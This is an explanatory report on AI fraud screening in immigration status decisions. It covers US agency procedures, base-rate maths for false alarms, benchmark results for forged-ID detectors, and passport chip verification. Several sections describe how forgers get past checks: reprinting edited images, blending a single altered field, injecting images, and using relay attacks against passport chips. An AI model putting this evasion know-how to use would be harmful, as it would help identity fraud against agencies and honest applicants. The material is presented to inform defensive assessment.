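# AI screening of visa, residence and citizenship applications when applicants try to deceive it

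## Status decisions, fraud and the two kinds of error

A status decision is an official decision to grant, refuse or withdraw a visa, a residence permit or citizenship. Governments make millions of these decisions every year. Most applicants are honest, but some submit forged papers, pose as another person, or claim a marriage, a job or a nationality that is not theirs. Immigration agencies have begun to check applicants' documents, faces, names, bank records and written statements for fraud using artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data. The software usually flags files for a closer look. An official still has to establish whether anyone lied, and can wrongly find fraud or miss it.

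### How an application becomes a decision

Who decides depends mostly on where the applicant is. Consular officers at embassies generally decide on visas for people abroad, while an immigration ministry or agency decides on residence and citizenship for people already in the country. *Implementing GAO's Recommendations Would Help Manage Fraud Risks in Immigration Benefit Programs* (Gambler, 2026), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the U.S. process. Many routes start with a petition, in which a relative or employer asks U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to recognise that a person fits an eligible category. Once USCIS approves the petition, a person already in the United States applies to the same agency for the status itself.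 A person abroad applies to the State Department for a visa, then travels to a port of entry and asks a border officer for admission, so three sets of officials may each make a decision about the same migrant.

At each stage the burden of proof lies with the applicant. An officer reads the file, runs checks and sometimes holds an interview. If the evidence falls short, a USCIS officer can send a request for evidence, which gives the applicant at most twelve weeks to reply, or a notice of intent to deny, which gives at most thirty days. USCIS used to tell its officers to send one or the other before refusing an incomplete application. A policy alert of 5 August 2026, USCIS's *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2026), restored their discretion to refuse such an application outright. The agency argued that people were filing placeholder applications to collect side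 benefits while they waited. But an honest applicant who forgets a document may now never get the chance to send it, as Pérez (2026) warned people with pending cases in *New USCIS Rule*. Asylum claims follow separate rules. Since July 2026, according to mitú's *What’s Actually Changed in U.S. Immigration Law In The Past Weeks*, USCIS can skip its own interview and send a claim straight to an immigration judge.

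USCIS can revoke an approved petition or rescind permanent residence because of fraud. The State Department said in October 2026 that it had revoked more than 300,000 visas under the current secretary of state, on grounds ranging from crime to misrepresentation. After a refusal, the applicant's options depend on the country and the type of status. Some people can appeal to a tribunal or court, some can only ask the agency to look again, and some can only apply again. For a person already in the country, a refusal may also lead to removal. USCIS's director, Edlow (2026), in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, told senators that since 20 January 2025 the agency's officers had issued about 196,600 notices to appear, which start removal proceedings before an immigration judge.

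### Who cheats

GAO defines immigration benefit fraud as knowingly misstating a fact that matters to the case to get a status the person would not otherwise qualify for. An honest mistake about a date is not fraud, and USCIS's fraud unit must find intent to deceive before it can record a finding of fraud. This requirement limits what software can determine. Image analysis may show that someone replaced the photograph in a passport scan, but not who replaced it or whether the applicant knew.

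Some applicants cheat alone, through a sham marriage, a false claim of kinship or an invented qualification. Others pay for help from attorneys, form preparers, interpreters or people posing as one of these. Gambler noted that in large schemes one attorney or a small group may file false forms for hundreds or thousands of clients. Employers also cheat, by making up a vacancy, overstating their ability to pay the wage or setting up a shell company to sponsor foreign workers. The scale of the fraud affects how an agency can detect it. A lone forger produces one odd file, but an agent who works in bulk tends to reuse addresses, phone numbers and templates, and this repetition is visible only when someone compares many files.

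In November 2026 the State Department published four cases on X that cover most of this range, and IANS's *US flags sham staffing firms, fake student records in visa fraud* (2026) gave the details:

- In a Caribbean country, petitioners posing as staffing companies used unregistered agents to recruit workers, charged them thousands of dollars in illegal fees and placed them in unauthorised, exploitative jobs under falsified contracts. Overstays rose more than fourfold. The embassy flagged dozens of petitions covering hundreds of workers.
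- A recruiting agency pushed unqualified people into American exchange programmes with fake transcripts and false claims that they were students. Consular staff tightened their vetting, identified 30 more fraudulent agencies and refused 250 visas.
- Applicants for immigrant visas in a South American country hid criminal records behind fraudulent police, court and prison certificates. The embassy switched to fully digital verification and investigated alongside local police, who helped it to refuse dozens of applicants; the police work also ended in over 15 arrests.
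- Fraud networks helped East African nationals, some of them potential security concerns, to claim another country's nationality with bogus papers from corrupt "fixers".

The department selected these cases for publicity and gave no total number of applications for comparison, so they are good evidence of how people cheat but not of how often they do. In IANS's account, the department credited tighter vetting, digital verification and police work, and did not mention AI.

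The Caribbean workers were as much victims of the scheme as beneficiaries, and an applicant may not know what an agent filed. Gambler's testimony gives an example. From 2022 the United States gave temporary entry, known as humanitarian parole, to people from certain countries if a supporter in the United States agreed to finance them. In early 2024 USCIS's fraud unit analysed 2.6 million supporter applications and found widespread signs of fraud. Filers had used the details of dead people and had attached images of fraudulent US passports to more than 3,000 forms, one of them with a photograph of the journalist Connie Chung. Some filers sent in false forms only to extract a fee from the would-be migrant, whose case then rested on the forgery. DHS suspended the main programmes in July 2024 and later ended the largest.

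### How far agencies already use AI

The World Economic Forum (2026) described AI as already part of visa processing, identity checks, border management and asylum work. The United States offers the most detail, because federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses in the DHS inventory for 2025, including a "Passport Anomaly Model". These inventories can be incomplete. In February 2025, the DHS inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 uses off an earlier inventory, including a face recognition system.

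Inventories also depend on how an agency classifies its tools. US rules impose extra risk controls on a "high-impact" system, one whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that DHS put 51 of its active uses in that class and 108 outside it. Another 46 were presumed high-impact under the rules, but the department decided that they were not, mostly arguing that the tool only supports a human decision. That argument is sound only if officers depart from a tool's output when the file gives them reason to.

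The USCIS Vetting Center is the clearest example of an agency building AI into its checks on status decisions. USCIS announced the centre, headquartered in Atlanta, on 5 December 2025 in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Establishes New Center to Strengthen Immigration Screening* (2025). Its staff use AI and both classified and unclassified records to give applications a supplementary review. They review pending applications and ones USCIS has already approved, starting with nationals of countries that the president has designated as a concern. The agency did not name any AI system in the announcement or publish an error rate.

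One of the centre's early tasks was Operation PARRIS, a re-examination of refugee cases that began with 5,600 refugees in Minnesota who did not yet have permanent residence. As Edlow described it, adjudicators ran new background checks, interviewed people again and reconsidered the merits of their claims, so human officers did much of the work. USCIS (2026) later reported that it had lifted holds on people vetted through the operation, and that it was building automatic alerts for biometric matches and new criminal records. The number of refugees who kept their status is less clear. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in April 2026, senators asked GAO to find out how many people USCIS had re-reviewed and with what results.

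AI is also moving into routine case handling. IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised a first AI-enabled system within 30 days. The system would first be used on the backlog in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protects from removal some people who came to the US as children and lets them work.

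### What each error costs

Any check that sorts submissions into genuine and fraudulent can make two kinds of error. The missed-fraud rate is the share of fraudulent submissions that the check accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine submissions that it rejects. Engineers who test biometric systems use the abbreviation APCER for the missed-fraud rate and BPCER for the false-alarm rate.

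Most checks produce a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a file is flagged. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest applicants. Testers often compare products by the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the missed-fraud and false-alarm rates are the same. The EER is convenient for ranking products, but an agency has no particular reason to operate at that threshold, because the two errors do different kinds of harm.

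A missed fraud gives someone a status they do not qualify for, which may let them stay, claim certain federal benefits and work towards citizenship. Sometimes it is also a security failure. For example, by July 2024 more than 1,400 people had arrived on parole with supporter details that belonged to dead people. Missed fraud can also leave workers with an employer who exploits them.

A false alarm harms one person, the applicant. If an officer looks into the flag and clears it, the applicant is delayed, and delay alone can do serious harm. Rivas (2026), a member of Congress from California, wrote to USCIS that constituents had lost jobs and were facing eviction because of slow DACA renewals. If the officer believes the flag, the applicant may lose a livelihood and the right to remain, as happened to students in Britain after accusations of cheating in English tests. A refugee may be sent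 back to the persecution they fled.

The errors also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. Missed fraud can surface years later, when an agent is arrested or a database improves. When an agency wrongly refuses an honest applicant for fraud, it usually counts the refusal as fraud it caught.

### What share of flags are correct

A low false-alarm rate sounds like a promise that most flags are right. Whether they are depends on the base rate, the share of all applications that are in fact fraudulent. Call the base rate p, the missed-fraud rate A and the false-alarm rate B. Fraudulent applications that the check flags make up p(1−A) of the total, and honest applications that it flags make up (1−p)B. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

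p(1−A) / [p(1−A) + (1−p)B]

If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent (a base rate of 1%), a check that misses 5% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones will catch 950 fraudulent applications, miss 50 and flag 2,970 honest ones. Only 24% of the 3,920 flagged files are therefore fraudulent. The check is still useful, since fraud is 24 times as common among flagged files as among all applications, and only about one unflagged file in 1,900 is fraudulent. But an officer who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse about three people for each fraudulent applicant caught.

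Catching more fraud would hardly change the share of flags that are correct, which would rise only to 25% even if the check missed no fraud. Cutting false alarms matters far more, since at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, 76% of flags would be correct. The base rate of fraud has just as strong an effect, as shown by running the same check on different groups of 100,000 applicants.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
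|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 475 | 2,985 | 14% |
| 1% | 950 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 2,700 | 78% |

Figures from the parole programmes fit the pattern, although they concern threats to security and public safety rather than fraud. The border agency's targeting centre compared a group of supporters of Venezuelan migrants with its records and flagged about 25% as potential matches. Manual review found that about 18% of the group were true matches, so 72% of the flags were correct. If the centre missed nobody, its false-alarm rate was about 8.5%, nearly three times the rate in the worked example. Most flags were still correct because true matches were so common in that group. At a base rate of 1%, the same false-alarm rate would make only about one flag in ten correct.

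False alarms also add up when an application goes through several separate checks, such as tests of the applicant's documents, face, name and finances. With five independent checks, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, about 14% of honest applicants would receive at least one flag.

To use the formula on a real programme, an agency needs to know p, and there is little American data on it. Edlow reported that officers had referred nearly 33,000 cases to the fraud unit since January 2025, and that investigators had found fraud in 65% of the more than 21,000 cases they completed, which means they closed more than 7,000 without identifying fraud. The 65% is not a base rate, because officers chose those cases for looking suspicious. More referrals would not provide one, since they contain no information about the files that nobody suspected. GAO found in 2022 that USCIS had assessed fraud risks for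 only a few types of benefit, and by February 2026 the agency still had not put in place the regular assessments, or the evaluations of its antifraud work, that GAO recommended. To estimate how much fraud it receives and how much gets through, an agency would have to fully investigate a random sample of applications, flagged or not.

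## Detecting forged documents from images

When people apply online, an agency usually receives only pictures of their documents. An officer who holds a passport can tilt it, feel the printing and shine ultraviolet light on it, but software that checks a picture has only what the scanner or camera recorded. Most research on this software comes from banks and the firms that verify customers for them, a duty the industry calls "know your customer" (KYC). Visa offices face many of the same forgeries, but they also collect papers that banks rarely ask for.

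### What a picture preserves

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, compares ways of capturing images of them. A flatbed scanner works at 300 to 1,200 dots per inch under even light, which preserves fine security printing. A phone photo loses some of that detail to blur, glare and compression, but it keeps the faint noise of the phone's sensor and often shows whether the camera was pointing at a card or at a screen. Video also captures movement and how the document reflects changing light. A cue that works for one kind of capture may fail for another, so an agency that buys a detector built for phone photos cannot assume it will work on the scans in its files.

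A hologram typically covers the holder's photograph and changes colour and shape as the document tilts, which a video can capture but a single picture cannot. *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (Pouliquen, Chazalon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that takes the median colour of each pixel over the whole video as the background, subtracts it from every frame and keeps only the bright, strongly coloured areas. A classifier then checks whether each frame looks like the expected hologram, and the document passes if enough frames do.

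The researchers tested the new hologram checker on kinds of forgery that were not in its training data. It caught 93% of the videos in which a forger played glare, coloured light or a laser over a printed copy, and 61% of those in which the forger had added real holographic film. Two earlier methods caught 2% to 3% of the film forgeries, because they accept any hologram-like shimmer. But the new checker caught only 28% of the videos in which a forger swapped two or three printed copies in front of the camera, each showing the hologram from a different angle. A plain classifier that used the whole frame caught 90% of these, so an agency would do better to run both. The researchers had no new genuine samples, so the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar documents is unknown.

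### The traces that each forgery leaves

A forged document usually carries traces of how it was made. When someone photographs a screen, the pixel grids of the screen and the camera's sensor overlap imperfectly and produce wavy bands called moiré. Printers build up colours from tiny dots, which are visible in a sharp photograph of a reprint. Because both patterns repeat at regular intervals, detectors often apply a Fourier transform, which separates an image into repeating patterns of different widths, so that faint moiré or printer dots stand out as peaks.

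Edits within a picture leave subtle marks. A pasted photograph may have a hard edge or the wrong lighting. Every camera also adds a faint grain to its images through hardware flaws and processing, and a patch from another picture interrupts that grain. TruFor, a public tool that many researchers use as a baseline, extracts the grain with a neural network, combines it with the visible picture, and produces a map of suspicious areas and an overall score.

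Detectors can also check the content. Documents of the same type and period differ little except in the holder's details, so a slightly heavy font or a field placed too low stands out. The fields must agree with each other. A passport cannot expire before its date of issue, and the printed name should match the one in the machine-readable lines at the foot of the page.

Das and colleagues sorted forgeries by the skill and tools they require. The table follows their account.

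| Forgery | How the forger makes it | Main traces | What hides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint or screen copy | Prints or displays a picture of a document and photographs it again | Moiré, printer dots | Very sharp screens, glossy paper |
| Copied field | Pastes a portrait, signature or text from another document of the same type | Edges, mismatched noise and lighting | Printing and photographing the result |
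| AI-edited field | Uses a generative model to swap the face or rewrite a name or date | Blurred boundaries, uneven noise, wrong or malformed characters | Careful blending, good reprinting, lamination |
| Wholly generated document | Has a model produce the background, layout and details | Layout errors, impossible or contradictory fields | Working from an accurate template |

A forger can hide signs of editing by printing the edited image and photographing it again, because the new photograph has a single, consistent grain. But the printer leaves dots and the wrong surface texture, which can reveal the forgery.

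The document's script also affects how easy a forgery is to spot. Das and colleagues had generative models rewrite text fields 200 times in English, Chinese and Bengali. The models produced correct characters in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali. For now, malformed characters are a strong clue on Chinese and Bengali documents, but forgers can avoid them by using an ordinary font, and better models may stop producing them.

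### Results on reprints, screen copies and pasted photographs

In a presentation attack, someone shows a camera or scanner a fake object, such as a printed card or a screen. The main public test of detectors for such attacks on ID cards is an annual competition run by two German research institutions, Hochschule Darmstadt and Fraunhofer IGD, and the Spanish identity-verification company Facephi. *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Damer and colleagues, 2024) reports that only five teams made valid entries in the first round. It also notes that many earlier detectors had been trained on small collections and tested on images from the same source, so good scores were weak evidence that they would work on other cards.

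*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) reused the previous year's 23,851 secret test images, which show cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. In one track, every team trained on the same 12,000 images of invented cards, and the Dragons team won. The other track let teams train on any data. Incode, an American identity-verification company, won it with a model trained on about 218,000 images, most of them real. The table gives each model's equal error rate and the share of genuine cards it rejected when set to miss 10%, 5% or 1% of forgeries.

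| Model | Equal error rate | False alarms at 10% missed | At 5% missed | At 1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry of 2024 | 21.87% | 46.06% | 65.82% | 90.70% |
| Dragons, 2025, shared invented cards | 11.34% | 13.21% | 24.39% | 61.04% |
| Incode, 2025, own data | 6.36% | 2.56% | 9.08% | 23.04% |
| Organisers' best model, private data | 6.07% | 3.06% | 7.90% | 23.64% |

The fall from 21.87% to 6.36% in a year overstates the progress. The organisers' models had already beaten every entrant in 2024, and the model they built to the same design a year later did about as well as Incode's. Much of the gain came from an entrant catching up with the organisers, who had large collections of real cards. Tapia and colleagues concluded that the number of genuine images matters a great deal. Panama's cards were the hardest in both tracks, and the shared training set contained none.

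Stricter settings miss fewer forgeries but flag many more honest applicants. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants send a forged card. Set to miss 1% of forgeries, Incode's model would catch 990 of them and flag about 22,800 honest people, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. Set to miss 10%, it would catch 900 and flag about 2,500 honest people, so 26% of its flags would be correct. The second setting is more useful to an agency with few investigators, even though it misses ten times as many forgeries.

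In 2026 the competition added passports and attracted 63 teams. Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* reported that one team won both tracks, and that team was again Incode. On the shared training data, Incode reported an equal error rate of 8.42%, compared with 10.68% for the next team and a median near 24%. Results on the open track were much worse. The winning score, a weighted average of the false-alarm rates at 10%, 5% and 1% missed fraud, was 68.71%, up from 14.76% the year before. The false-alarm rate is highest at 1% missed fraud, so the winner must have rejected at least 68.71% of genuine documents at that setting. The documents and attacks had changed, so the two years are not comparable, but this result fits poorly with Facephi's statement that error rates have fallen in both tracks. Facephi also acknowledged that no system yet has a low error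 rate on documents from every country.

A detector may not need a large collection of cards to adapt to a new country. According to a summary by Das and colleagues, Rocamora and colleagues adapted a model using genuine and forged examples of just 50 people's cards from each new country. Its equal error rate averaged 3.10% across Chile, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The study tested only screen copies and colour prints, the forgeries that leave the most obvious physical traces.

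### Why injected images get through

In an injection attack, the forger feeds a false image into the system digitally, so no real camera captures the forged document. This takes some technical skill if the system requires a live photograph, because the forger has to do something like replace the camera's stream using software. If a visa portal accepts uploaded files, the forger only has to edit the file before sending it. The 2025 ID-card competition did not include injected images.

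A detector that has learned to spot physical traces treats moiré, printer dots and odd surfaces as signs of forgery, and their absence as a sign that the card is genuine. If a forger photographs a genuine residence card and changes the expiry date in the file, the image still shows real plastic and security printing, with no moiré, so every physical cue suggests that the card is genuine. The only evidence of forgery is in the few pixels around the date, and forgers' blending tools are good at smoothing these over.

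Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested four public forgery detectors, without retraining them, in *FantasyID*. They designed 362 ID cards for invented people, printed them on plastic and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. They then used AI tools to swap the faces or rewrite the text in these images, and ran the detectors on the results. They calculated each detector's error rate as the average of its missed-fraud and false-alarm rates, so guessing would give 50%. On swapped faces, the error rate was 38% for MMFusion, 48% for TruFor, 50% for UniFD and 58% for FatFormer.

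On the main set of text edits, MMFusion scored 24% and TruFor 31%, while UniFD and FatFormer scored close to chance. The text edits left sharp cut-out outlines, which TruFor and MMFusion are good at finding, but the face-swapping tool blurred the join. UniFD and FatFormer are designed to detect wholly artificial images, and they shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which wipes out small edits.

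Part of the error on edited text came from the choice of threshold. TruFor ranked genuine cards above cards with edited text almost perfectly. But the researchers had chosen the threshold on one set of cards, to let 10% of forgeries through. At that threshold, TruFor rejected 62% of the genuine cards in the test, which included new designs. An agency would have to set the threshold on its own documents and check it whenever a country issues a new card.

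Idiap, the same Swiss institute, helped to run a public competition on injected images later in 2025. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, by Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, describes the results. The organisers gave teams the fantasy cards for training, then tested them on other fantasy cards and on 20,000 unseen images of real documents, some edited with AI. Only six of the 26 teams beat plain TruFor. Entries were ranked by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more forgeries and flags fewer genuine documents. The winner, Sunlight, scored 0.991 on fantasy cards but 0.719 on real documents, where the best score by any team was 0.788.

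Sunlight noticed that the genuine training images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones 75, so a detector could score well by learning to recognise compression. The team varied the compression at random during training to prevent this, but its score still fell sharply on real documents. Another team, Reagvis, added a rule that rejected impossible combinations of birth, issue and expiry dates, though a forger who changes one date can easily choose a plausible one. Reagvis also added simple checks on edges and fonts. Together, the rule and the checks raised the overall F1 score only from 0.706 to 0.709.

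The hardest forgeries changed a single field on a real document, such as a surname or an expiry date. The organisers adapted the text-editing model to the real documents, then used Poisson blending, which adjusts the new pixels so that colours continue smoothly across the join. No entry detected these edits better than chance or could show where they were. This is the challenge's most worrying result for immigration, because an applicant may need to change only one such field.

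Examining each field separately may help. Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, cropped out the face and each text field, scored each one, and used the most suspicious field's score for the whole document. The equal error rate was 25% for faces and 18% for text, while a model that examined the whole card at once performed close to chance. Cropping the text fields by hand made detection almost perfect, so much of the remaining error on text came from locating the fields. The test used only fantasy cards, and the DeepID results suggest the method would do worse on real ones.

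### Forgeries that detectors have not met before

Forgers change their methods, so a detector's score on familiar forgeries is a poor guide to how well it will detect future ones. Das and colleagues tested nine public models on forgeries that were new to all of them. They used AI to put new faces and text into the designs of real ID documents, printed 140 of the resulting cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They mixed these 560 images with 136 images of genuine documents. Because every forgery was a photographed card, the test did not measure how well the models detect injected images.

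At their default settings the models missed between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rejected none of the genuine documents but accepted 37% of the forged ones. Several specialist detectors rejected too many genuine documents. EdgeDoc, a DeepID entry, rejected 76% of them and still missed 31% of the forgeries. When the thresholds were strict enough to let through only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents. GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate, at 14%, although nobody had trained it for the task. The test was small, and stronger general models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, so the figures may understate how well such models now perform.

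Another approach is to look for forgeries that resemble each other, since cards made with the same equipment or template tend to share small peculiarities. Das and colleagues report that Li and colleagues adapted a vision model to identity documents using only American cards. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar-looking cards get similar numbers. Li and colleagues applied it to 20,448 Canadian IDs and looked for clusters. They found 276 forged cards, 222 of which existing detectors had missed.

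The result shows that comparing files can reveal bulk forgery even when each card looks genuine on its own. The detectors do not necessarily miss 80% of all forgeries, because the 276 are only those this search found, and nobody knows how many escaped both methods.

The FREUID Challenge of 2026 tried to make the test harder for detectors. Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* describes seven types of African and Asian documents, with forgeries that the company made using widely available AI editing tools, by physically altering printed cards, or both. Microblink printed the digital forgeries and photographed them to remove the digital noise that many detectors depend on. One of the two measures was the share of forgeries missed when 1% of genuine documents are wrongly flagged. This suits a visa office better than the equal error rate does, because most applicants are honest. D'elia's *What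 We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* reports 266 teams and more than 4,100 submissions but gives no error rates.

### Whether generative models can forge an identity document

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several families of image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano-Banana. He used them as an ordinary person might, without training them further, and inspected the results as a document examiner would. The models imitated the general look of a document but not its structure or the physical details that examiners check. Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk of AI forgeries good enough to pass forensic examination.

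The underground website OnlyFake sold realistic pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Das and colleagues recount that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. Customers reportedly used the pictures to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different standards and methods. Vinogradov asked whether an expert would take the result for a genuine document. A forger who uses OnlyFake needs a picture that passes a remote check, which may be automatic and involve no expert. A compressed phone photo also hides much of what an examiner would look at, such as the texture of the printing or the glitter of iridescent ink.

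OnlyFake advertised "neural networks" but may not have generated whole documents. Vinogradov thinks it more likely that the site filled in templates taken from real documents, perhaps using AI for portraits, signatures and blending. He found traces of ordinary image-editing software in samples from a similar service, VerifTools. This hypothesis about OnlyFake fits the evidence on edited documents. Forgers who can change the photograph and name on a good copy of a real passport do not need a model that can generate a convincing one from scratch.

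General AI models are also making templates easier to obtain. Das and colleagues showed that large multimodal models, which handle both text and images, can turn a picture of an ID card into a blank template to which a forger can add a new face and details. Cards without holograms or special inks are the most exposed, because a copy printed on blank plastic can look genuine. Vinogradov's finding therefore applies to the generators available in about 2025, used without special skill, and agencies should not assume it will last.

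### What the public datasets leave out

Privacy law prevents most collections of real identity documents from being made public, so researchers build substitutes. *IDNet* (2024) contains 837,060 artificial documents of 20 American and European types, which are not intended to replicate real documents exactly. *IDSPACE* (2026) generates test documents and adds simulated scanning marks to make the images more realistic. Only one of the public collections that Das and colleagues reviewed came from real identity documents. It consists of small patches from the IDs of about 30 people in Spain, so it cannot be used to check the layout of a whole card.

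Even the "genuine" examples used to train detectors can be flawed. Korshunov and colleagues pointed out that the widely used MIDV collections began with specimen documents from Wikimedia, from which the makers had digitally removed the word "specimen". A detector trained on these collections may learn to accept an edited picture as authentic. Researchers' mock documents are also physically simpler than real ones. Vinogradov noted that issuers combine secure paper or polycarbonate with several printing methods and laser engraving, each with its own texture, whereas researchers typically print their mock documents on an office printer and laminate them, or never print them.

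Das and colleagues found no public dataset that combined physical fakes, digital edits and wholly generated documents, and almost none that marked which part of a document was false. Most documents in the public datasets come from a few regions, and few are in non-Latin scripts. Detectors trained on this data are therefore more likely to flag genuine documents from countries it leaves out, and forgers may find those countries' documents easier to imitate.

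For immigration, the largest gap in these datasets is the lack of supporting documents. The datasets contain ID cards, passports and driving licences, but the visa frauds that the State Department described in November 2026 also involved student transcripts, work contracts, and police and court certificates. Such papers often have no hologram or standard national layout, so a detector has little to compare them with. An applicant can also type a false letter from scratch, which leaves no sign of editing.

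## Checking a document with its issuer

An applicant who types a false bank letter leaves no edited pixels for a detector to find, but the bank has no record of the account. An agency can catch this forgery by checking whether the issuer vouches for the contents. Some issuers vouch in advance by attaching a digital signature that anyone can check, as in passport chips. Most other papers in an immigration file have no digital signature, so an official has to contact the bank, university or police force that supposedly issued them.

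### How a passport chip check works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standard for passports. ICAO's *ePassport validation roadmap tool basics* explains that a country signs its passports with a secret private key. It publishes the matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The signature is meant to reveal changes to the holder's details, not to hide them, since anyone can read them on the photo page.

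Each country has at least two pairs of keys. One pair belongs to its Country Signing Certification Authority, on which trust in all its passports rests. The other belongs to a document signer, which signs the individual passports. The authority signs a certificate for the document signer, so a reader that trusts the authority's public key can also trust the passport. The 2015 edition of ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, which ICAO has since updated, describes a check that runs roughly as follows:

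1. The reader scans the printed lines at the foot of the photo page and derives an access key from the passport number, date of birth and expiry date. Most chips open only to a reader that has this key, so a stranger cannot read a closed passport in someone's bag.
2. The reader takes a signed list of hashes from the chip. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data changes the code.
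3. The reader checks the signature on the list with the document signer's public key. It then checks that the country's authority signed the document signer's certificate and has not revoked it.
4. The reader copies the name, photograph and other details from the chip, computes their hashes and compares them with the signed list.
5. An officer or the software compares the chip's data with the printed page, to make sure that the chip belongs to the booklet.

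A forger who changes the expiry date on the chip fails at step 4, and one who writes a new list of hashes fails at step 3 for lack of the private key. A thief with stolen blank booklets has genuine paper but cannot sign the data either. The check is therefore far stronger than image forensics, which could not reliably find a single altered field on a real document. It also has no threshold to set.

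*A Survey of System Security in Contactless Electronic Passports* (2010) notes that a passport reader needs a network connection only to fetch updated lists of revoked certificates. The issuing country therefore does not learn that its citizen is applying for a visa or asylum elsewhere.

The check depends on having the right public key for each country. ICAO runs a directory of certificates, but countries do not distribute all their certificates through it, according to *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, an article from the Secure Identity Alliance, an industry body. Each receiving country must also confirm a signing authority's certificate through a separate channel, and ICAO notes that many combine several factors into a trust rating. If an agency has no trusted certificate for a country, it cannot complete the check for any of that country's citizens,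 including honest applicants.

### Copied chips and relay attacks

A forger can copy all the readable data on a genuine chip, including the signature, to another chip, and the copy will pass the signature check. Changing the photograph would make the check fail, so the copy is useful only to someone who looks like the real holder and has a matching booklet.

ICAO's standard includes optional tests that detect copied chips. In active authentication, the issuing country stores a private key in a part of the chip that no reader can copy, and puts the matching public key among the signed data. The reader sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the reader checks the signature with the public key. A copied chip cannot produce a valid signature because it lacks the private key.

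Chip authentication also detects copied chips, but without a signature. The reader creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the chip the public one. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret. They use this secret to encrypt the rest of the exchange. A copy cannot work out the secret, so the exchange fails. Chip authentication also protects the holder's privacy better. In active authentication, a reader could choose a number that encodes the time and place for the chip to sign, and would then have signed proof that the passport was there.

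Countries decide whether to put these tests on their chips, and inspection systems do not have to support them. A copy gets through if either the chip or the inspection system lacks them.

A relay attack defeats both tests. One accomplice holds a device close to a genuine passport, while another presents a device that imitates a passport chip to the official reader. The devices pass messages between the reader and the genuine chip, which produces every reply. In *A Note on the Relay Attacks on e-passports* (2007), Hlavac and Rosa experimented on Czech passports and traced the weakness to ISO 14443, the radio standard that the chips use. *An Asymptotically Optimal RFID Authentication Protocol Against Relay Attacks* (2008) explains that the standard gives a chip so much time to reply that the reader does not notice the added delay. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents relays by checking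 that the chip is close by, but the security methods in ICAO's 2015 standard include no such check.

At a counter, an impostor would still have to hand over a booklet that matched the relayed data. If applicants read the chip at home with their own phones, the agency never sees the booklet and cannot tell whether the passport is in the room. Das and colleagues list relay attacks and the need for a special reader among the limits of chip checks, and consider these checks unsuitable for many remote procedures. A successful remote check shows that someone has access to a genuine passport, but the agency still has to establish that this person is the holder.

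### What a failed chip check means

ICAO recommends that border systems show officers at least three results: success, no response from a chip, and failure. A passport may not respond because it has no chip or because the chip is broken. The officer should check whether the issuing country's passports ought to have chips, and look for signs of deliberate damage. A forger has good reason to destroy a chip, since officers must then rely on the printed page.

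A "failure" result can cover very different problems. If the hashes do not match, someone has probably changed the data, or the chip is corrupt. If the agency lacks the country's certificate, the problem is in the agency's own records. ICAO warns that a system that shows one result for every failure could send large numbers of people to a second inspection. Under its standard, an unusable chip does not by itself make a passport invalid. A visa office should therefore record which step failed. It could ask an applicant with a dead chip to replace the passport, but a missing certificate is no reason to suspect the applicant.

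### Genuine passports obtained by deception

The signature proves that a country issued a passport, but not that it was issued to the right person. The passport industry uses the term "falsely obtained genuine" for a real passport that someone got with a false application, and Secure Identity Alliance separates these from counterfeits and stolen blanks. The chip of such a passport passes every test above, and the holder's face matches the photograph in it because the country put that person's photograph there.

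Deception often starts with a birth certificate, which officials call a "breeder document" because other identity documents depend on it. Printed Electronics Now's *Veridos welcomes new ICAO travel document specifications* (2021) reported that forgers were paying more attention to breeder documents, but its source was Veridos, which sells secure identity documents.

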